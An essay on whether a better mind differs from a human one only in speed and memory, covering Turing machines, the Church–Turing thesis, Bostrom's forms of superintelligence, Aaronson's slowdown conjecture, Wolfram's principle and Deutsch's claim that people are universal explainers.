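# Does the Quality of a Mind Reduce to Speed, Memory and Time?

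## Universal computation and the idea of a better mind

Computational universality is the ability to carry out any program, given enough time and memory. Alan Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, described the first machine with this ability. Its operations are so simple that a person with a pencil and enough paper can do everything it does. Some people argue that if a person can work through the steps of any program, and a program can reproduce thinking, then a person could in principle work through the thoughts of any mind. According to this view, called the reduction claim, minds above the threshold of universality differ only in speed and memory, so no mind could be better in kind than a human one. Nick Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, grants the formal point but answers that what matters is what a mind can do with finite memory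 in reasonable time.

### Turing's clerk

In 1936 a "computer" was a person who did calculations by fixed rules. Thousands of them worked in businesses, government offices and research establishments, and Turing's machine is an idealised model of one. He devised it to address a problem in logic. The German mathematician David Hilbert had wanted a mechanical method for deciding whether any given formula of a standard logical system is provable. Turing suspected that no such method exists, but to prove this he first had to define precisely what a method is.

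Turing pictured a clerk writing symbols on squared paper, "like a child's arithmetic book", and removed whatever the work didn't need. He replaced the two-dimensional page with one long strip of squares. The clerk uses a finite stock of symbols, because in an infinite stock some would look too much alike to tell apart. He can take in only a limited number of squares at a glance. For example, nobody can see at once whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number. He shifts his attention only a limited distance at a time and changes one symbol at a time. What he does next depends on the symbols in front of him and on his "state of mind", and Turing assumed that only finitely many states of mind matter.

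Turing offered a way to avoid that last assumption, which may seem to smuggle in the whole of human intelligence. Suppose the clerk does a single step, then leaves and forgets about the job. He has to leave a note with enough instructions for him to do one more step when he returns and to write the next note. The note replaces the state of mind. Because everything needed to continue is on the paper, the calculation could stretch over years, or pass from one clerk to another, and give the same result.

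### Adding one

A Turing machine is an abstract model of a clerk doing a calculation, and it includes only what the calculation requires. The machine has a tape divided into squares, a head that scans one square at a time, a finite number of internal states and a finite table of rules. For each combination of state and scanned symbol, the table specifies what the head writes, which way it moves and which state comes next.

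Turing's first example of a machine prints 0 and 1 alternately for ever. A machine that adds one to a binary number is hardly more complicated. Binary notation has only the digits 0 and 1, and its columns stand for ones, twos, fours, eights and so on, so 1011 is eleven. To add one by hand, you start at the right-hand end and move left, changing each 1 to a 0 until you reach a 0 or run out of digits, then you write a 1 there and stop. The machine needs two states, here named "seek", which finds the right-hand end, and "carry", which does the adding.

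| State | Symbol scanned | Write | Move | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seek | 0 | 0 | right | seek |
| seek | 1 | 1 | right | seek |
| seek | blank | blank | left | carry |
| carry | 1 | 0 | left | carry |
| carry | 0 | 1 | none | stop |
| carry | blank | 1 | none | stop |

If the tape holds 1011 and the machine starts in "seek" on the leftmost digit, the first four steps take the head past the four digits. On the fifth step, the machine reads a blank, moves back one square and switches to "carry". On the sixth, it reads the final 1, writes 0 and moves left, and on the seventh it does the same to the next 1. On the eighth, it reads a 0, writes 1 and stops. The tape now holds 1100, which is binary for twelve. The bottom row of the table is for numbers like 111, where every 1 becomes 0 and the answer needs an extra digit.

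The six rows work for a number of any length, even if the clerk following them has never heard of binary arithmetic and thinks the digits are drawings of sticks and hoops.

### One machine for every program

The machine above can only add one. But its table can be written as a string of symbols and put on a tape. Turing coded each rule as five parts in a row: the present state, the scanned symbol, the symbol to write, the move and the next state. He then designed a universal machine whose tape begins with the coded table of another machine, followed by a record of that machine's tape contents, head position and state.

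The universal machine works in a cycle. It marks the current state and scanned symbol in the latest record. It then goes back through the coded rules, comparing symbols one by one, until it finds the rule that begins with the same pair. It writes a new record at the end of the tape, with that rule's changes made, and starts again. With different rules at the front of the tape, the same machine does a different job. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing* gives the modern parallel of software that lets one computer simulate another.

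Because of all this searching and copying, the universal machine needs a great many steps to simulate one step of the other machine. The eight steps of the addition above would take it many hundreds at least. This slowdown is usually expressed as a factor, *k*. If one system finishes a computation in time *t*, a system with a slowdown factor of *k* needs *k* × *t* to reproduce it. Turing did not estimate *k*. In his design it grows as the computation runs, because the old records pile up between the rules and the latest record, and the head has to cross them every time.

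Rough values of *k* are easy to find for people standing in for machines. In 1947 Turing expected the Automatic Computing Engine, an early electronic computer then being designed, to do the work of about 10,000 human computers. Processors have since become much faster. Bostrom estimates that a modern one runs at about two billion cycles per second. A person who did one cycle's work every second and never slept would need about 63 years to reproduce what it does in one second.

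Universal computation also requires memory that can grow without limit. A Turing machine's tape holds only finitely many symbols at any moment, but more tape is always available when needed. No real computer or clerk has an unlimited supply of storage. People who call a person with pencil and paper universal are assuming that the paper never runs out.

### What the Church–Turing thesis covers

Logicians call the kind of procedure Turing had analysed an effective method. Jack Copeland, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), gives four conditions that such a method must meet. It must consist of a finite number of exact instructions. It must produce the result in a finite number of steps if someone carries it out without error. A human being must be able to carry it out, in practice or in principle, using only paper and pencil. And it must demand no insight,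 intuition or ingenuity from that person. His example is the truth-table test, which shows whether a formula of elementary logic is true in every case. A clerk could do it by rote for any formula, but each extra variable doubles the number of rows in the table, and a formula with thirty variables needs more than a billion rows.

This definition describes an ideal clerk who makes no errors. Whether real clerks come close to that over a long calculation is a separate question. The condition about insight applies only to following the instructions, not to devising them.

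The Church–Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine can compute whatever an effective method can. The American logician Alonzo Church shares the name because he reached an equivalent claim in the same year as Turing, by a quite different route. Several other definitions of computability followed, and although most looked unlike Turing's, they all produced exactly the same set of computable functions. Nobody has found an effective method that a Turing machine cannot carry out. But "effective method" is an informal notion, and Turing did not think his thesis could be proved mathematically. He wrote that "propaganda" was more appropriate than proof for a closely related claim.

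The logician Kurt Gödel thought Turing's definition of mechanical procedure was correct beyond doubt, but he objected to the finite list of states of mind. He wrote that a mind in use is "not static, but constantly developing", so the number of its states might grow without limit. This objection barely affects an account of rote calculation, but it is more serious for anyone who wants to treat a whole mind as one fixed table of rules.

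According to the thesis, a clerk working by rote cannot compute anything that a Turing machine cannot. The reduction claim depends on the converse, that a Turing machine cannot compute anything that the clerk cannot. No one seriously disputes this, because a machine's table is a finite list of exact instructions that a person can follow. Turing wrote in 1948 that a man with paper, pencil and rubber, under strict discipline, "is in effect a universal machine".

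Neither direction shows that a Turing machine can reproduce what a brain does, though many writers have credited Turing with proving it. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* collects examples, including the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland's claim that, by Turing's results, an ordinary digital computer with the right program, enough memory and enough time can compute "any rule-governed input-output function". Copeland points out that Turing proved only that his universal machine can compute whatever any *Turing machine* can. Other kinds of machine are conceivable, such as one that does each step in half the time of the step before. It would get through infinitely many steps in a finite time, and could determine, for any program, whether that program ever halts, which no Turing machine can do.

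Nobody proposes that brains work like that. The example shows only that such machines are logically possible, so whether one could exist is a question for physics. In 1980 Robin Gandy, who had been Turing's doctoral student, proved that a Turing machine can simulate any device that satisfies four general principles, which include limits on how small its parts can be and how fast signals travel between them. The proof covers devices with many parts working in parallel, as a brain's do, but not those whose states vary continuously. A broader claim, the Deutsch–Wolfram thesis, is that a universal Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any chosen degree of accuracy. It is named after the physicists David Deutsch and Stephen Wolfram, who each published a version in 1985, and Copeland, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, counts it as an open question. The known ways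 it could fail involve exotic or idealised physics, and no one has identified a process in the brain that a Turing machine cannot simulate. It is therefore reasonable to assume that brains can be simulated, but the reduction claim depends on this as a separate assumption, because Turing's mathematics does not prove it.

### Three ways to exceed a human mind

Bostrom uses "superintelligence" to mean intellects that greatly outperform the best current human minds across many very general domains, and he distinguishes three forms of it.

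A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster", where "much" means several orders of magnitude. Bostrom's simplest example is a detailed software copy of a human brain running on fast hardware. At ten thousand times the speed of the original, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it would do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

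A collective superintelligence is a large number of smaller intellects, organised so that together they vastly outperform any current cognitive system across many very general domains. Bostrom imagines a planet like Earth with a million times the population. If one person in ten billion has the gifts of a Newton or an Einstein, about 700,000 such people would be alive there at once.

Bostrom defines a quality superintelligence as "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter". He admits that the notion is murky, since nobody has met such a mind, and explains it through comparisons. Elephants and whales probably have brains with more raw computing power than ours, yet they have no complex structured language and little capacity for abstract reasoning or long-term planning. Some people are born unable to recognise a simple tune although the rest of their mind works normally.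 Such abilities evidently depend on particular circuitry as well as processing power, and there may be others for which no human has the circuitry. The quality of a superintelligence's thinking would exceed ours by at least as much as ours exceeds that of elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees. In 1993 the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge had similarly distinguished a human-equivalent mind that merely runs faster from one that is stronger in some further way.

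A believer in the reduction claim can accept the first two forms of superintelligence, since the claim allows for improvement through faster hardware and more minds. Animals are not a serious problem for the claim either. It concerns only minds above the threshold of universality, and an elephant falls below that threshold because it will not work through a table of rules on request. The believer denies that there is a further step of the same sort above us. On this view, quality superintelligence either amounts to speed and memory or does not exist.

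The argument for that denial takes more than Turing's results. They establish that an ideal clerk can carry out any Turing machine's program, and the remaining premises need support from elsewhere. In full it runs:

1. For any mind, there is a finite program with which a Turing machine could reproduce that mind's thinking.
2. A person with enough time and paper, who makes no errors, can carry out any such program.
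3. A person can get hold of the program, either by discovering it or by receiving it from someone else.
4. Whoever carries out a program that reproduces a mind's thinking can thereby do whatever that mind can do, understanding included.
5. If two minds can do the same things given enough time and memory, they differ only in speed and memory, and no difference of that sort, however large, makes one of them better in kind.

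The conclusion is that no mind is better in kind than a human mind, and that all minds above the threshold of universality differ only in speed and memory.

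## The case that minds differ only in speed and memory

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, came to the reduction claim in *The Singularity Is Far* (2008), a response to the inventor Ray Kurzweil's prediction that people would be able to upload their brains to computers by about 2045. Aaronson thought uploading was compatible with the laws of physics, though probably a very long way off. But he had "real trouble with" the idea that future AIs would be no more comprehensible to us than we are to dogs or snails.

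### A ceiling on computing power

He argues this by comparing Turing machines with a weaker device, the finite automaton. A finite automaton has a finite number of internal states and no tape to write on. It reads its input once, from left to right, and outputs yes or no.

Suppose an automaton with ten states has to check whether a string consists of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. There are eleven possible runs of a's from one to eleven letters long, so at least two of them must leave the automaton in the same state. If the runs of three and seven do, the automaton must give the same answer to aaabbb and aaaaaaabbb, although only aaabbb is correct, because its state is its only record of what it has read. Adding states only postpones the failure, since an automaton with a million states must still confuse two of the first million and one runs.

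A Turing machine can check whether a string has equal numbers of a's and b's by crossing off one a for every b. It differs in kind from a finite automaton, which can't do this for strings of every length, however fast it runs.

Adding a second tape, a two-dimensional sheet, or a head that can move straight to any square doesn't produce another jump like this one. These additions make a machine faster or easier to program, but none lets it compute anything new. As Aaronson put it, "There is a ceiling to computational expressive power." A machine with one tape can imitate a machine with two by storing the contents of both on its single tape and moving back and forth between them. A job that took *t* steps then takes roughly *t*² steps, but the machine can still complete it.

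He thought the same was probably true of minds. A person who thought ten thousand times faster than us would be "a pretty impressive fellow", but we could still follow what such people did by playing their history "in extreme slow motion".

Aaronson's example is an analogy. It shows only that a series can have one enormous step and then stop, so we can't infer from the gap between dogs and humans, as people often do, that something else could be equally far beyond humans. It doesn't show that the series of minds does stop. "Expressive power" here means the set of functions that a machine can compute with unlimited time and tape, and showing that comprehension has the same ceiling requires a further argument.

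A complexity theorist posting as lazygraduatestudent tried to make this case in an online exchange with the essayist Gwern Branwen in about 2016, while conceding that Turing completeness was "merely an analogy". The theorist argued that smart people, unlike chimpanzees, can learn to search by brute force for the solution to any well-specified problem, and that a decent mathematics student who works hard enough seems able to understand any known proof, including those written by geniuses. Branwen replied that plenty of people drop out of mathematics courses or never understand a proof. The example of the student is still fairly good evidence that talent at finding proofs can far exceed the talent needed to follow them. But students usually meet the great proofs after other mathematicians have spent decades simplifying them, and the example covers only proofs by human geniuses.

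### The slowdown conjecture

In May 2012 Alexander Kruel, a reader of Aaronson's blog, asked him whether complexity theory limits an AI's ability to improve itself. Aaronson's reply included a sharper version of his 2008 argument. He conjectured that, for any physically possible AI, slowing it down by some factor *k* would let a reasonably intelligent human understand it "perfectly well". He called this a strong guess based on the Church–Turing thesis, and mentioned that David Deutsch, who holds that people can explain anything explicable, had argued for something similar. He wrote that the remaining issue was "merely" that *k* could be something like 10²⁰.

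Aaronson did not say where that number came from, but a rough count of the work involved in simulating a chip gives the same figure. Imagine a chip with a hundred billion switching elements, each of which updates a billion times a second. A clerk works out one update per second by hand. Then:

*k* = 10¹¹ elements × 10⁹ updates per second × 1 second per update = 10²⁰

One second of the chip's activity would take the clerk about three trillion years, some 230 times the age of the universe. In a life of eighty years without sleep, the clerk would get through 25 trillionths of that second.

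The same multiplication works for any ordinary digital machine of fixed size, since it has a finite number of parts that change at a finite rate. (If the machine keeps adding parts, no constant *k* is large enough.) So the conjecture would be close to trivial if it were only about carrying out an AI's steps. It is controversial only because it is about understanding the AI, so Aaronson needs the premise that someone who can carry out a mind's computation can thereby come to understand it. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wondered whether that reasoning would also imply that a fast, immortal dog understands calculus.

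The wording also assumes that the human is "reasonably intelligent", which excludes some people without defining the threshold. They must also live as long as the job takes and have somewhere to keep their notes. Branwen objected that a brain with 80 billion neurons has no obvious way to simulate an AI with 160 billion. In reply, lazygraduatestudent said the person could use pencil and paper, "at least in theory". That is the right answer for a simulation, but a person who understands something usually has a good part of it in their head, and nobody knows how much of an understanding can be kept in notes instead.

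Aaronson also allows *k* to differ from one AI to another. His conjecture would still be true if there were an endless series of better and better minds, each needing a larger *k* than the last.

### What Aaronson has said since

Aaronson does not seem to have withdrawn the conjecture. In *On being wrong about AI* (2023), he regretted having said in 2009 that superhuman AI might, for all he knew, be thousands of years away. But the argument about a ceiling never depended on that judgement about timing.

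Some of his later remarks are harder to fit with the claim that minds differ only in speed and memory. In *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* (2022), his debate with the psychologist, he described a superintelligence as exceeding the mathematician John von Neumann in understanding and insight by as much as von Neumann exceeded an average person, and added that he didn't mean "mere memory or calculation speed". This is close to Bostrom's quality superintelligence. The following year he told the interviewer Daniel Filan (2023) that he saw no reason to think the human brain was the limit of possible intelligence, since mundane things like its energy supply and the width of the birth canal had held it back. In a 2024 talk, *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, he listed several possibilities that smart people take seriously, including an AI that becomes "to us as we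 are to chimpanzees".

None of this contradicts the slowdown conjecture outright. A mind could have far more insight than von Neumann, and a patient human could still understand it if it were slowed by a factor of 10²⁰. But if insight is something other than speed and memory, as the reply to Pinker suggests, someone can accept the conjecture and reject the reduction claim.

Autumn 2026 provided a rough test of the idea of slow-motion understanding. On October 6 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results found by AI. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reported the next day that people had understood almost none of the proofs. One of them settled the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for many years. She found this one nearly unreadable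 and called its central construction "alien craziness". Some of the difficulty was due to bad writing, though. The citations were often irrelevant, and when she asked an AI model for two of the key claims, it assembled them from pieces scattered across the paper.

In November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used the company's models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17.4 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which computers can check proofs. At ten seconds a line and 2,000 hours a year, a person would need about 24 years to read it. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, wrote that mathematicians would be satisfied only when they could reconstruct the ideas for themselves. He still attributed the gap between mathematicians and the models to speed, writing that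 the reconstruction would probably take years because mathematicians "move only at biological speeds".

In at least one case, people have already caught up with an AI's ideas. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song on their new method for connecting every point in a network with links of the lowest total weight. Researchers had looked for a method this fast for decades. The main ideas came entirely from an AI model, and the three researchers then verified, simplified and clarified them.

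This mildly supports the conjecture for today's systems. But people trained those systems on human mathematics, and proofs are unusually well suited to human understanding because each step has to follow from earlier ones by rules that humans chose. The conjecture also implies that humans could understand the mind that found a proof, which requires much more than understanding the proof itself.

### Wolfram's principle

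Stephen Wolfram argued in 2002 that much simpler processes already reach the highest level of computational sophistication. According to his principle of computational equivalence, almost any process that isn't obviously simple carries out computations as sophisticated as those of any other process.

His favourite evidence comes from cellular automata. In the simplest kind, a row of cells, each black or white, changes all at once according to a fixed rule. Under the one known as Rule 110, a white cell turns black if the cell to its right is black, and a black cell turns white if both of its neighbours are black. Otherwise nothing changes. Starting from a single black cell, the first few rows are:

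| Step | Cells (1 = black, 0 = white) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0001 |
| 1 | 0011 |
| 2 | 0111 |
| 3 | 1101 |

Matthew Cook, who worked for Wolfram, proved that this rule is universal, meaning that with the right starting row it can run any program. Wolfram reasons that if such a simple rule is universal, universality must be common in nature, and turbulent air has it as well as brains. Since nothing lies above that level, he concludes that no mind could be more sophisticated than ours as a computer, and that ours is no more sophisticated than the weather. In his view, the details of our history and purposes are what set human intelligence apart.

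The principle is a hypothesis that Cook's proof supports but doesn't establish. Even if it's true, it rules out a superior intelligence only if computational sophistication, in Wolfram's sense, is the sole scale on which minds can be better or worse. Isaac Newton and a thunderstorm are equal on that scale. Someone who accepts this must either deny that Newton was more intelligent than a thunderstorm or admit that intelligence depends on something else, which a superior mind might have more of.

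Wolfram's argument is also hard for most defenders of the reduction claim to use, because they rely on a threshold with humans above it and other animals below. If the weather is above the threshold, elephants surely are too. Humans and elephants would then both be universal systems, and under the reduction claim two universal systems cannot differ in kind.

Wolfram also argues that many systems are computationally irreducible, meaning that no method of finding out what they will do is much quicker than going through the steps. If he is right, a superintelligence would have no shortcut for these systems either, though it could go through the steps faster than we can.

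### The argument from learning

People in online debates about AI often argue that once animals evolved complex language and abstract thought, somewhere between honeybees and humans, they could learn any concept that anything can learn. Paper and computers let people work with concepts too big to hold in mind all at once. On this view, a universal learner has no further step of the same kind to take, so a superintelligence would be like a very clever person with a bigger working memory, better recall and a longer attention span.

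Focusing on what a mind can learn avoids some of Wolfram's trouble with the weather. An ant's nervous system could perhaps run any program if suitably rewired, but no one can teach an ant to do that. People can learn how a Turing machine works, and they invented the idea.

Differences between people are a problem for this view. If someone with an IQ of 80 could master quantum mechanics given a thousand years and a good library, it's unclear why so many people get stuck on school algebra and stay stuck. If they couldn't, then on this view people must become universal learners somewhere above 80, and it's hard to believe that the change happens sharply at 95 or 110. But if the ability varies gradually from one person to the next, there is no obvious reason why it should be complete in the cleverest human alive.

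Defenders of this view can fairly ask for an example of a concept that no human could ever grasp. Nobody has one, but we shouldn't expect anyone to, because such a concept would probably look to humans like any other subject in which they aren't making progress.

### Three conclusions that people run together

"Minds differ only in speed and memory" can mean that no mind could compute a function we can't, that no mind would be incomprehensible to us, or that no mind would have a large advantage over us. People who argue for one of these claims often end up asserting another.

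The best-supported claim is that a better mind couldn't compute any function that ours couldn't compute with enough time and memory. Given Turing's results, this needs only the assumption that a Turing machine can simulate every physically possible mind. Aaronson's ceiling and Wolfram's principle are both about this claim, and Bostrom accepts it too. But it is a very weak claim about a mind, because it is equally true of Rule 110, a simple cellular automaton.

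Aaronson's conjecture adds that there are no incomprehensible minds. A person can consistently accept the point about computable functions and reject this one, by denying that following a mind's steps is enough to understand its thoughts. The support for the claim is that students learn the proofs of geniuses and mathematicians make sense of the proofs of AIs, which covers only minds fairly close to our own.

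Neither of the other two claims implies that no mind would have a large advantage, and Aaronson has never suggested that either does. In the same 2012 reply, he wrote that he saw no computability or complexity barrier to an AI improving itself. The relevant limits he knew of were physical, and he put them at about 10⁴³ operations per second and 10⁶⁹ quantum bits per square metre of surface. He knew of no fundamental reason why an AI couldn't keep upgrading its hardware towards those limits "long after it had left humans in the dust". In *Every call* (2026), he wrote of "newly superhuman AI mathematicians".

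An AI also doesn't need to solve a problem completely to have an advantage. Even a computer the size of the galaxy may be unable to work out who would win from a random position in the board game Go if both sides played perfectly. But as lazygraduatestudent pointed out, an AI may only need to beat humans, who also find Go hard.

Speed alone could give a mind a large advantage. In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (2022), Aaronson imagined a simulation of Albert Einstein running a thousand times faster than the original. He argued that, given the physics of 1904, it would discover special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later. If it could talk to similar simulations of von Neumann, Jane Austen and others, he thought the group would soon be the main intellectual force on Earth. He chose this example because it assumes nothing that might turn out to be impossible,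 except that a computer can simulate a brain.

Pinker doubted that the speed would help so much. Experiments would still take just as long, and the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity. If each extra symbol in a theory doubles the number of candidates, a search that runs a thousand times faster reaches theories only ten symbols longer. Science advances because people look in the right small part of the space, which according to Pinker depends on "the quality of the intelligence, not just its raw speed". Aaronson answered that a simulated Einstein would already have Einstein's gift for looking in the right places, and the speed would add to it. This is a good defence of the thought experiment, but it assumes that the simulated mind has the gift before it is sped up.

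The computer scientist Ernest Davis pressed that point in the comments below the debate. He imagined a mediocre scientist from 1910 who rejected relativity, atoms and Darwinian evolution, but who thought a thousand times faster. Davis expected thousands of mediocre papers and no breakthroughs. If this scientist differed from Einstein only in speed and memory, enough extra time and paper would let him match Einstein. A believer in the reduction claim can reply that a thousandfold speedup is too little, and that given enough time the scientist would try everything, including relativity. Otherwise they have to admit that Einstein had a better way of thinking, which extra speed would not have given the other scientist.

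## Deutsch's thesis that people can explain anything explicable

David Deutsch, the Oxford physicist who founded the theory of quantum computation, thinks other people could understand anything Einstein understood. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that humans are universal explainers, meaning they can create and understand any explanation that can be understood at all. If so, no mind could be as far above us as we are above chimpanzees, because we could understand any idea it had.

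Deutsch claims more than Aaronson, who conjectured only that a human could understand any AI if it ran slowly enough. Deutsch thinks humans could also have come up with the AI's ideas themselves. Turing's results can't establish that on their own, since Turing's clerk only follows instructions someone else has written.

### Brains that evolved on one planet

Deutsch argues against a view he finds in the biologists J. B. S. Haldane and Richard Dawkins. Haldane suspected that the universe is "queerer than we *can* suppose". Our eyes evolved to notice things like fruit and predators, and they can't detect neutrinos or the colours of most stars. Dawkins reasons that our brains likewise evolved to cope with events on roughly human scales of size and time, so we have no reason to expect them to make sense of the rest of the universe, and we have been lucky if they have managed it so far.

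Deutsch accepts this argument for other animals but not for people. A bird's wings will work on an island it has never visited, but not a few kilometres higher up, where the air is too thin. Monkeys and apes can't make vitamin C, and without it they fall ill and die. Human bodies can't make it either, but people found out that they needed it and learned to produce it in farms and factories. So our biology doesn't limit us as a monkey's does, because we can create the knowledge to get round its limits.

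He supports this with an argument about what is physically possible. He argues that, given the right knowledge, people can make any change to the world that no law of nature forbids. If there were changes that no law forbids but that no amount of knowledge could bring about, that would be a regularity in nature. Deutsch holds that every regularity has an explanation, so this one would follow from some law, and that law would forbid those changes after all.

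Even if this argument is sound, it shows only what people could do with the right knowledge, not that they can discover that knowledge.

### The dilemma for Martin Rees

The astrophysicist Martin Rees has speculated that some aspects of reality may be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's, and that there might be forms of intelligence we can't conceive. Deutsch replies with a dilemma about what our brains supposedly lack.

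If our brains lack speed or memory, we can add more with tools. People have used paper as extra memory for centuries, and computers provide speed as well. Deutsch quotes Einstein's remark, "My pencil and I are more clever than I." Another mind also couldn't have a larger repertoire of computations, since brains and computers are already universal.

Deutsch says that if people lack something else, which no machine could supply, then Rees is claiming that the world is not explicable. He calls this "tantamount to an appeal to the supernatural".

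That charge depends on his view that the details of a good explanation are hard to change without spoiling it. The ancient Greeks explained winter by the grief of the goddess Demeter, whose daughter Persephone had to spend part of each year in the underworld. A different god with a different grievance would have explained winter equally well. The modern explanation, that the Earth's axis is tilted, is hard to change in this way. It also correctly implies that Australia has summer during the European winter. Deutsch thinks that a realm only superhumans could explain would be like the realm of the Greek gods, because we could say whatever we liked about it. He adds that such a realm would affect the part of the world we think we understand, so we wouldn't really understand that part either.

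The reply about speed and memory is reasonable, although it leaves open whether someone who works through a computation on paper understands it. The reply about everything else is much weaker. Rees was talking about things that humans can't explain, and Deutsch treats them as things that nobody can explain. Deutsch himself says that the world is stranger than other apes can conceive, and that doesn't make quantum theory supernatural. So an orderly world can contain explanations that some of its inhabitants will never reach. Deutsch would say that chimpanzees don't create explanations at all, and that everything that does has the same reach. But the dilemma was supposed to show that they have the same reach, so he can't assume it here.

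Deutsch is right that "only a superior mind could understand this" is a useless answer to any particular puzzle. A physicist would be wrong to give up on dark matter for that reason. But Rees was only saying what might be the case, not trying to explain anything, and philosophers who believe in cognitive closure have argued for that possibility in more detail. A limit on our understanding also wouldn't ruin the explanations we already have. Newton, for example, explained the tides without knowing why masses attract each other.

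### Conjecture and criticism

A universal computer can run any program. Deutsch points out that your washing machine almost certainly contains one, which could do astrophysics if it had enough memory and the right program. But that computer doesn't explain anything, because explaining requires producing ideas that nobody has given it.

Deutsch takes his account of how people find explanations from the philosopher Karl Popper. Someone notices a problem, such as a conflict between two of their beliefs. They guess at an explanation, look for faults in it, and change or replace it if they find any. A guess that survives usually raises new problems, and they start again.

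Deutsch thinks even imitation works like this. *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (Deutsch, 2019) describes a prehistoric learner who watches someone cut a groove in a piece of wood and gather dry kindling to put in it. To copy a complicated new skill, the learner has to guess what each action is for. Bayesian updating, which adjusts the probabilities of hypotheses as evidence comes in, can help choose between guesses, but Deutsch argues that it can't generate a new one.

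Deutsch thinks this is the only way to create explanations, so he concludes that all thinking beings, biological or artificial, must think in fundamentally the same way. He calls them all people. He told Nautilus that any beings on other planets who can create explanations "are like us in the most important way".

The same applies to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which Deutsch means a program that can create explanations. An AGI could learn chess, but it could also decide mid-game to play for the most interesting position instead of a win, or invent a different game. A chess engine can't consider such ideas, and its designers made it good at chess by narrowing what it considers. Deutsch thinks that making an AGI would be more like raising a child than ordinary programming, and that AGIs should have full human rights.

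Deutsch expects people to be alike in how they think. He has a separate reason, drawn from the history of inventions, for expecting no limit to what they can explain. The highest Roman numeral in ordinary use stood for a thousand, so anyone writing a much larger number had to repeat it many times. Indian mathematicians could write any whole number with ten digits whose values depend on their positions. Deutsch calls this a jump to universality, in which a small improvement turns a limited system into an unlimited one. He finds similar jumps in alphabets, printing and computers, and he thinks our ancestors gained the ability to explain in the same way.

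The jump may have had no visible effect at first. Deutsch thinks early humans could already think creatively, but for hundreds of thousands of years they used this creativity mainly to copy their elders, and their cultures suppressed anything new. This would explain why people with brains like ours made so little progress for so long. It also makes the thesis harder to check, because a mind could be able to explain anything explicable and show almost no sign of it.

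In the book, Deutsch is fairly cautious about claiming that there is only one kind of explainer. "My guess is that every AI is a person", he writes, using "AI" for what he later calls AGI. He allows that there could be intermediate levels of universality, but tentatively assumes that there aren't because he knows of no plausible argument for them. In Naval's *Deutsch Files III*, an interviewer mentioned a claim that Deutsch had said Popper proves AI can't be superintelligent. Deutsch denied saying it and asked what such a proof could be based on.

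### Dwarkesh Patel's objections

In *David Deutsch*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pressed Deutsch on whether his thesis fits what we know about real people and animals. Deutsch began by dividing his argument into hardware and software. He argued that the brain's hardware can run any program, within the limits of its speed and memory. If someone built a computer that thought faster than a brain, we could use the same technology to speed up our own thinking.

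He applied this to specialised brain parts as well. Suppose mathematical insight, or love, depends on a part of the brain that some people are born without. That part affects the rest of the brain only by sending electrical signals and changing the concentrations of chemicals. A device that computed which signals to send and which chemicals to adjust could do the same job, so a person fitted with it would gain the missing ability.

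Patel doubted that anyone could expand the speed and memory of a human brain so easily, but he put the point aside to talk about software. His doubt is serious because computers have standard connections for extra memory, while nobody knows how to add memory to a brain so that its contents become part of the person's thinking. Deutsch's argument implies at most that such a device is possible, not that we'll have one by the time we need it. In his 2019 essay, Deutsch called it a fallacy to worry that AGIs are uniquely dangerous because they could run on ever better hardware. He argued that the same technology will speed up human thought, but this is a prediction about engineering that universality gives no reason to believe.

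Patel then asked whether all humans can explain what the cleverest humans can. He said that 21 to 24 per cent of Americans score at the lowest level of the National Adult Literacy Survey and can't do things like find the expiry date on a driving licence or add up a bank deposit slip. If they couldn't learn to explain quantum computing, he asked, wouldn't the theory of universal explainers fail?

Deutsch said that they could learn it. Some people have brain damage so severe that they can't, but he thought 24 per cent of the population was far too many for hardware to be the cause. He concluded that the rest must differ in software, which for him includes a person's ideas, interests and culture. His example was Brett Hall, who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to do the work. Some of Deutsch's relatives, who had to migrate to a very alien place, quickly learned languages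 they had never wanted to speak. A person who thinks in terms of pride and fear instead of logic would have to learn much more than a language, but Deutsch thought they could do it.

Patel found it mysterious that people would choose to do badly on tests and take worse-paid jobs, when a simpler explanation was that they were less able. Deutsch replied that a culture builds its jobs around the abilities its educated members happen to have. If every good job required Mandarin, Hall would end up in a bad one, and people might wrongly blame his brain.

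The survey is weak evidence against Deutsch, because someone can score badly after very little schooling or soon after arriving in a country. But his answer would fit any evidence. If a person studies quantum computing for thirty years and still doesn't understand it, Deutsch can say that their software wasn't ready or that they didn't want to understand it enough. And if software can keep one person from understanding a subject for their whole life, some software that all humans share might keep all of us from understanding something.

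Patel also said that the IQs of identical twins raised apart have a correlation of about 0.8, roughly what you'd get by testing the same person on different days. Deutsch replied that correlations are everywhere and don't reveal causes. He suggested that IQ might depend on how adults treat a child between the ages of three and a half and four and a half, and that adults might respond unconsciously to some feature of the child's appearance, which identical twins would share. He offered this only to show that other causes are possible. It fails his own test for explanations, since you could change the age or the feature and it would fit the data just as well.

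Deutsch resisted the twin studies more than his thesis required. Universal explainers can differ in speed and memory, and genes could affect both. He also told Patel that software can be genetic, as long as people can change it later. Inherited differences in IQ would contradict his thesis only if they stopped some people from ever understanding things that others can.

The most important disagreement was over Patel's example of a cat that climbs onto a counter and jumps at a door handle, although it has never seen another cat do this. The cat seems to be testing a theory about the handle. If this is a limited form of creativity, human creativity might be limited too.

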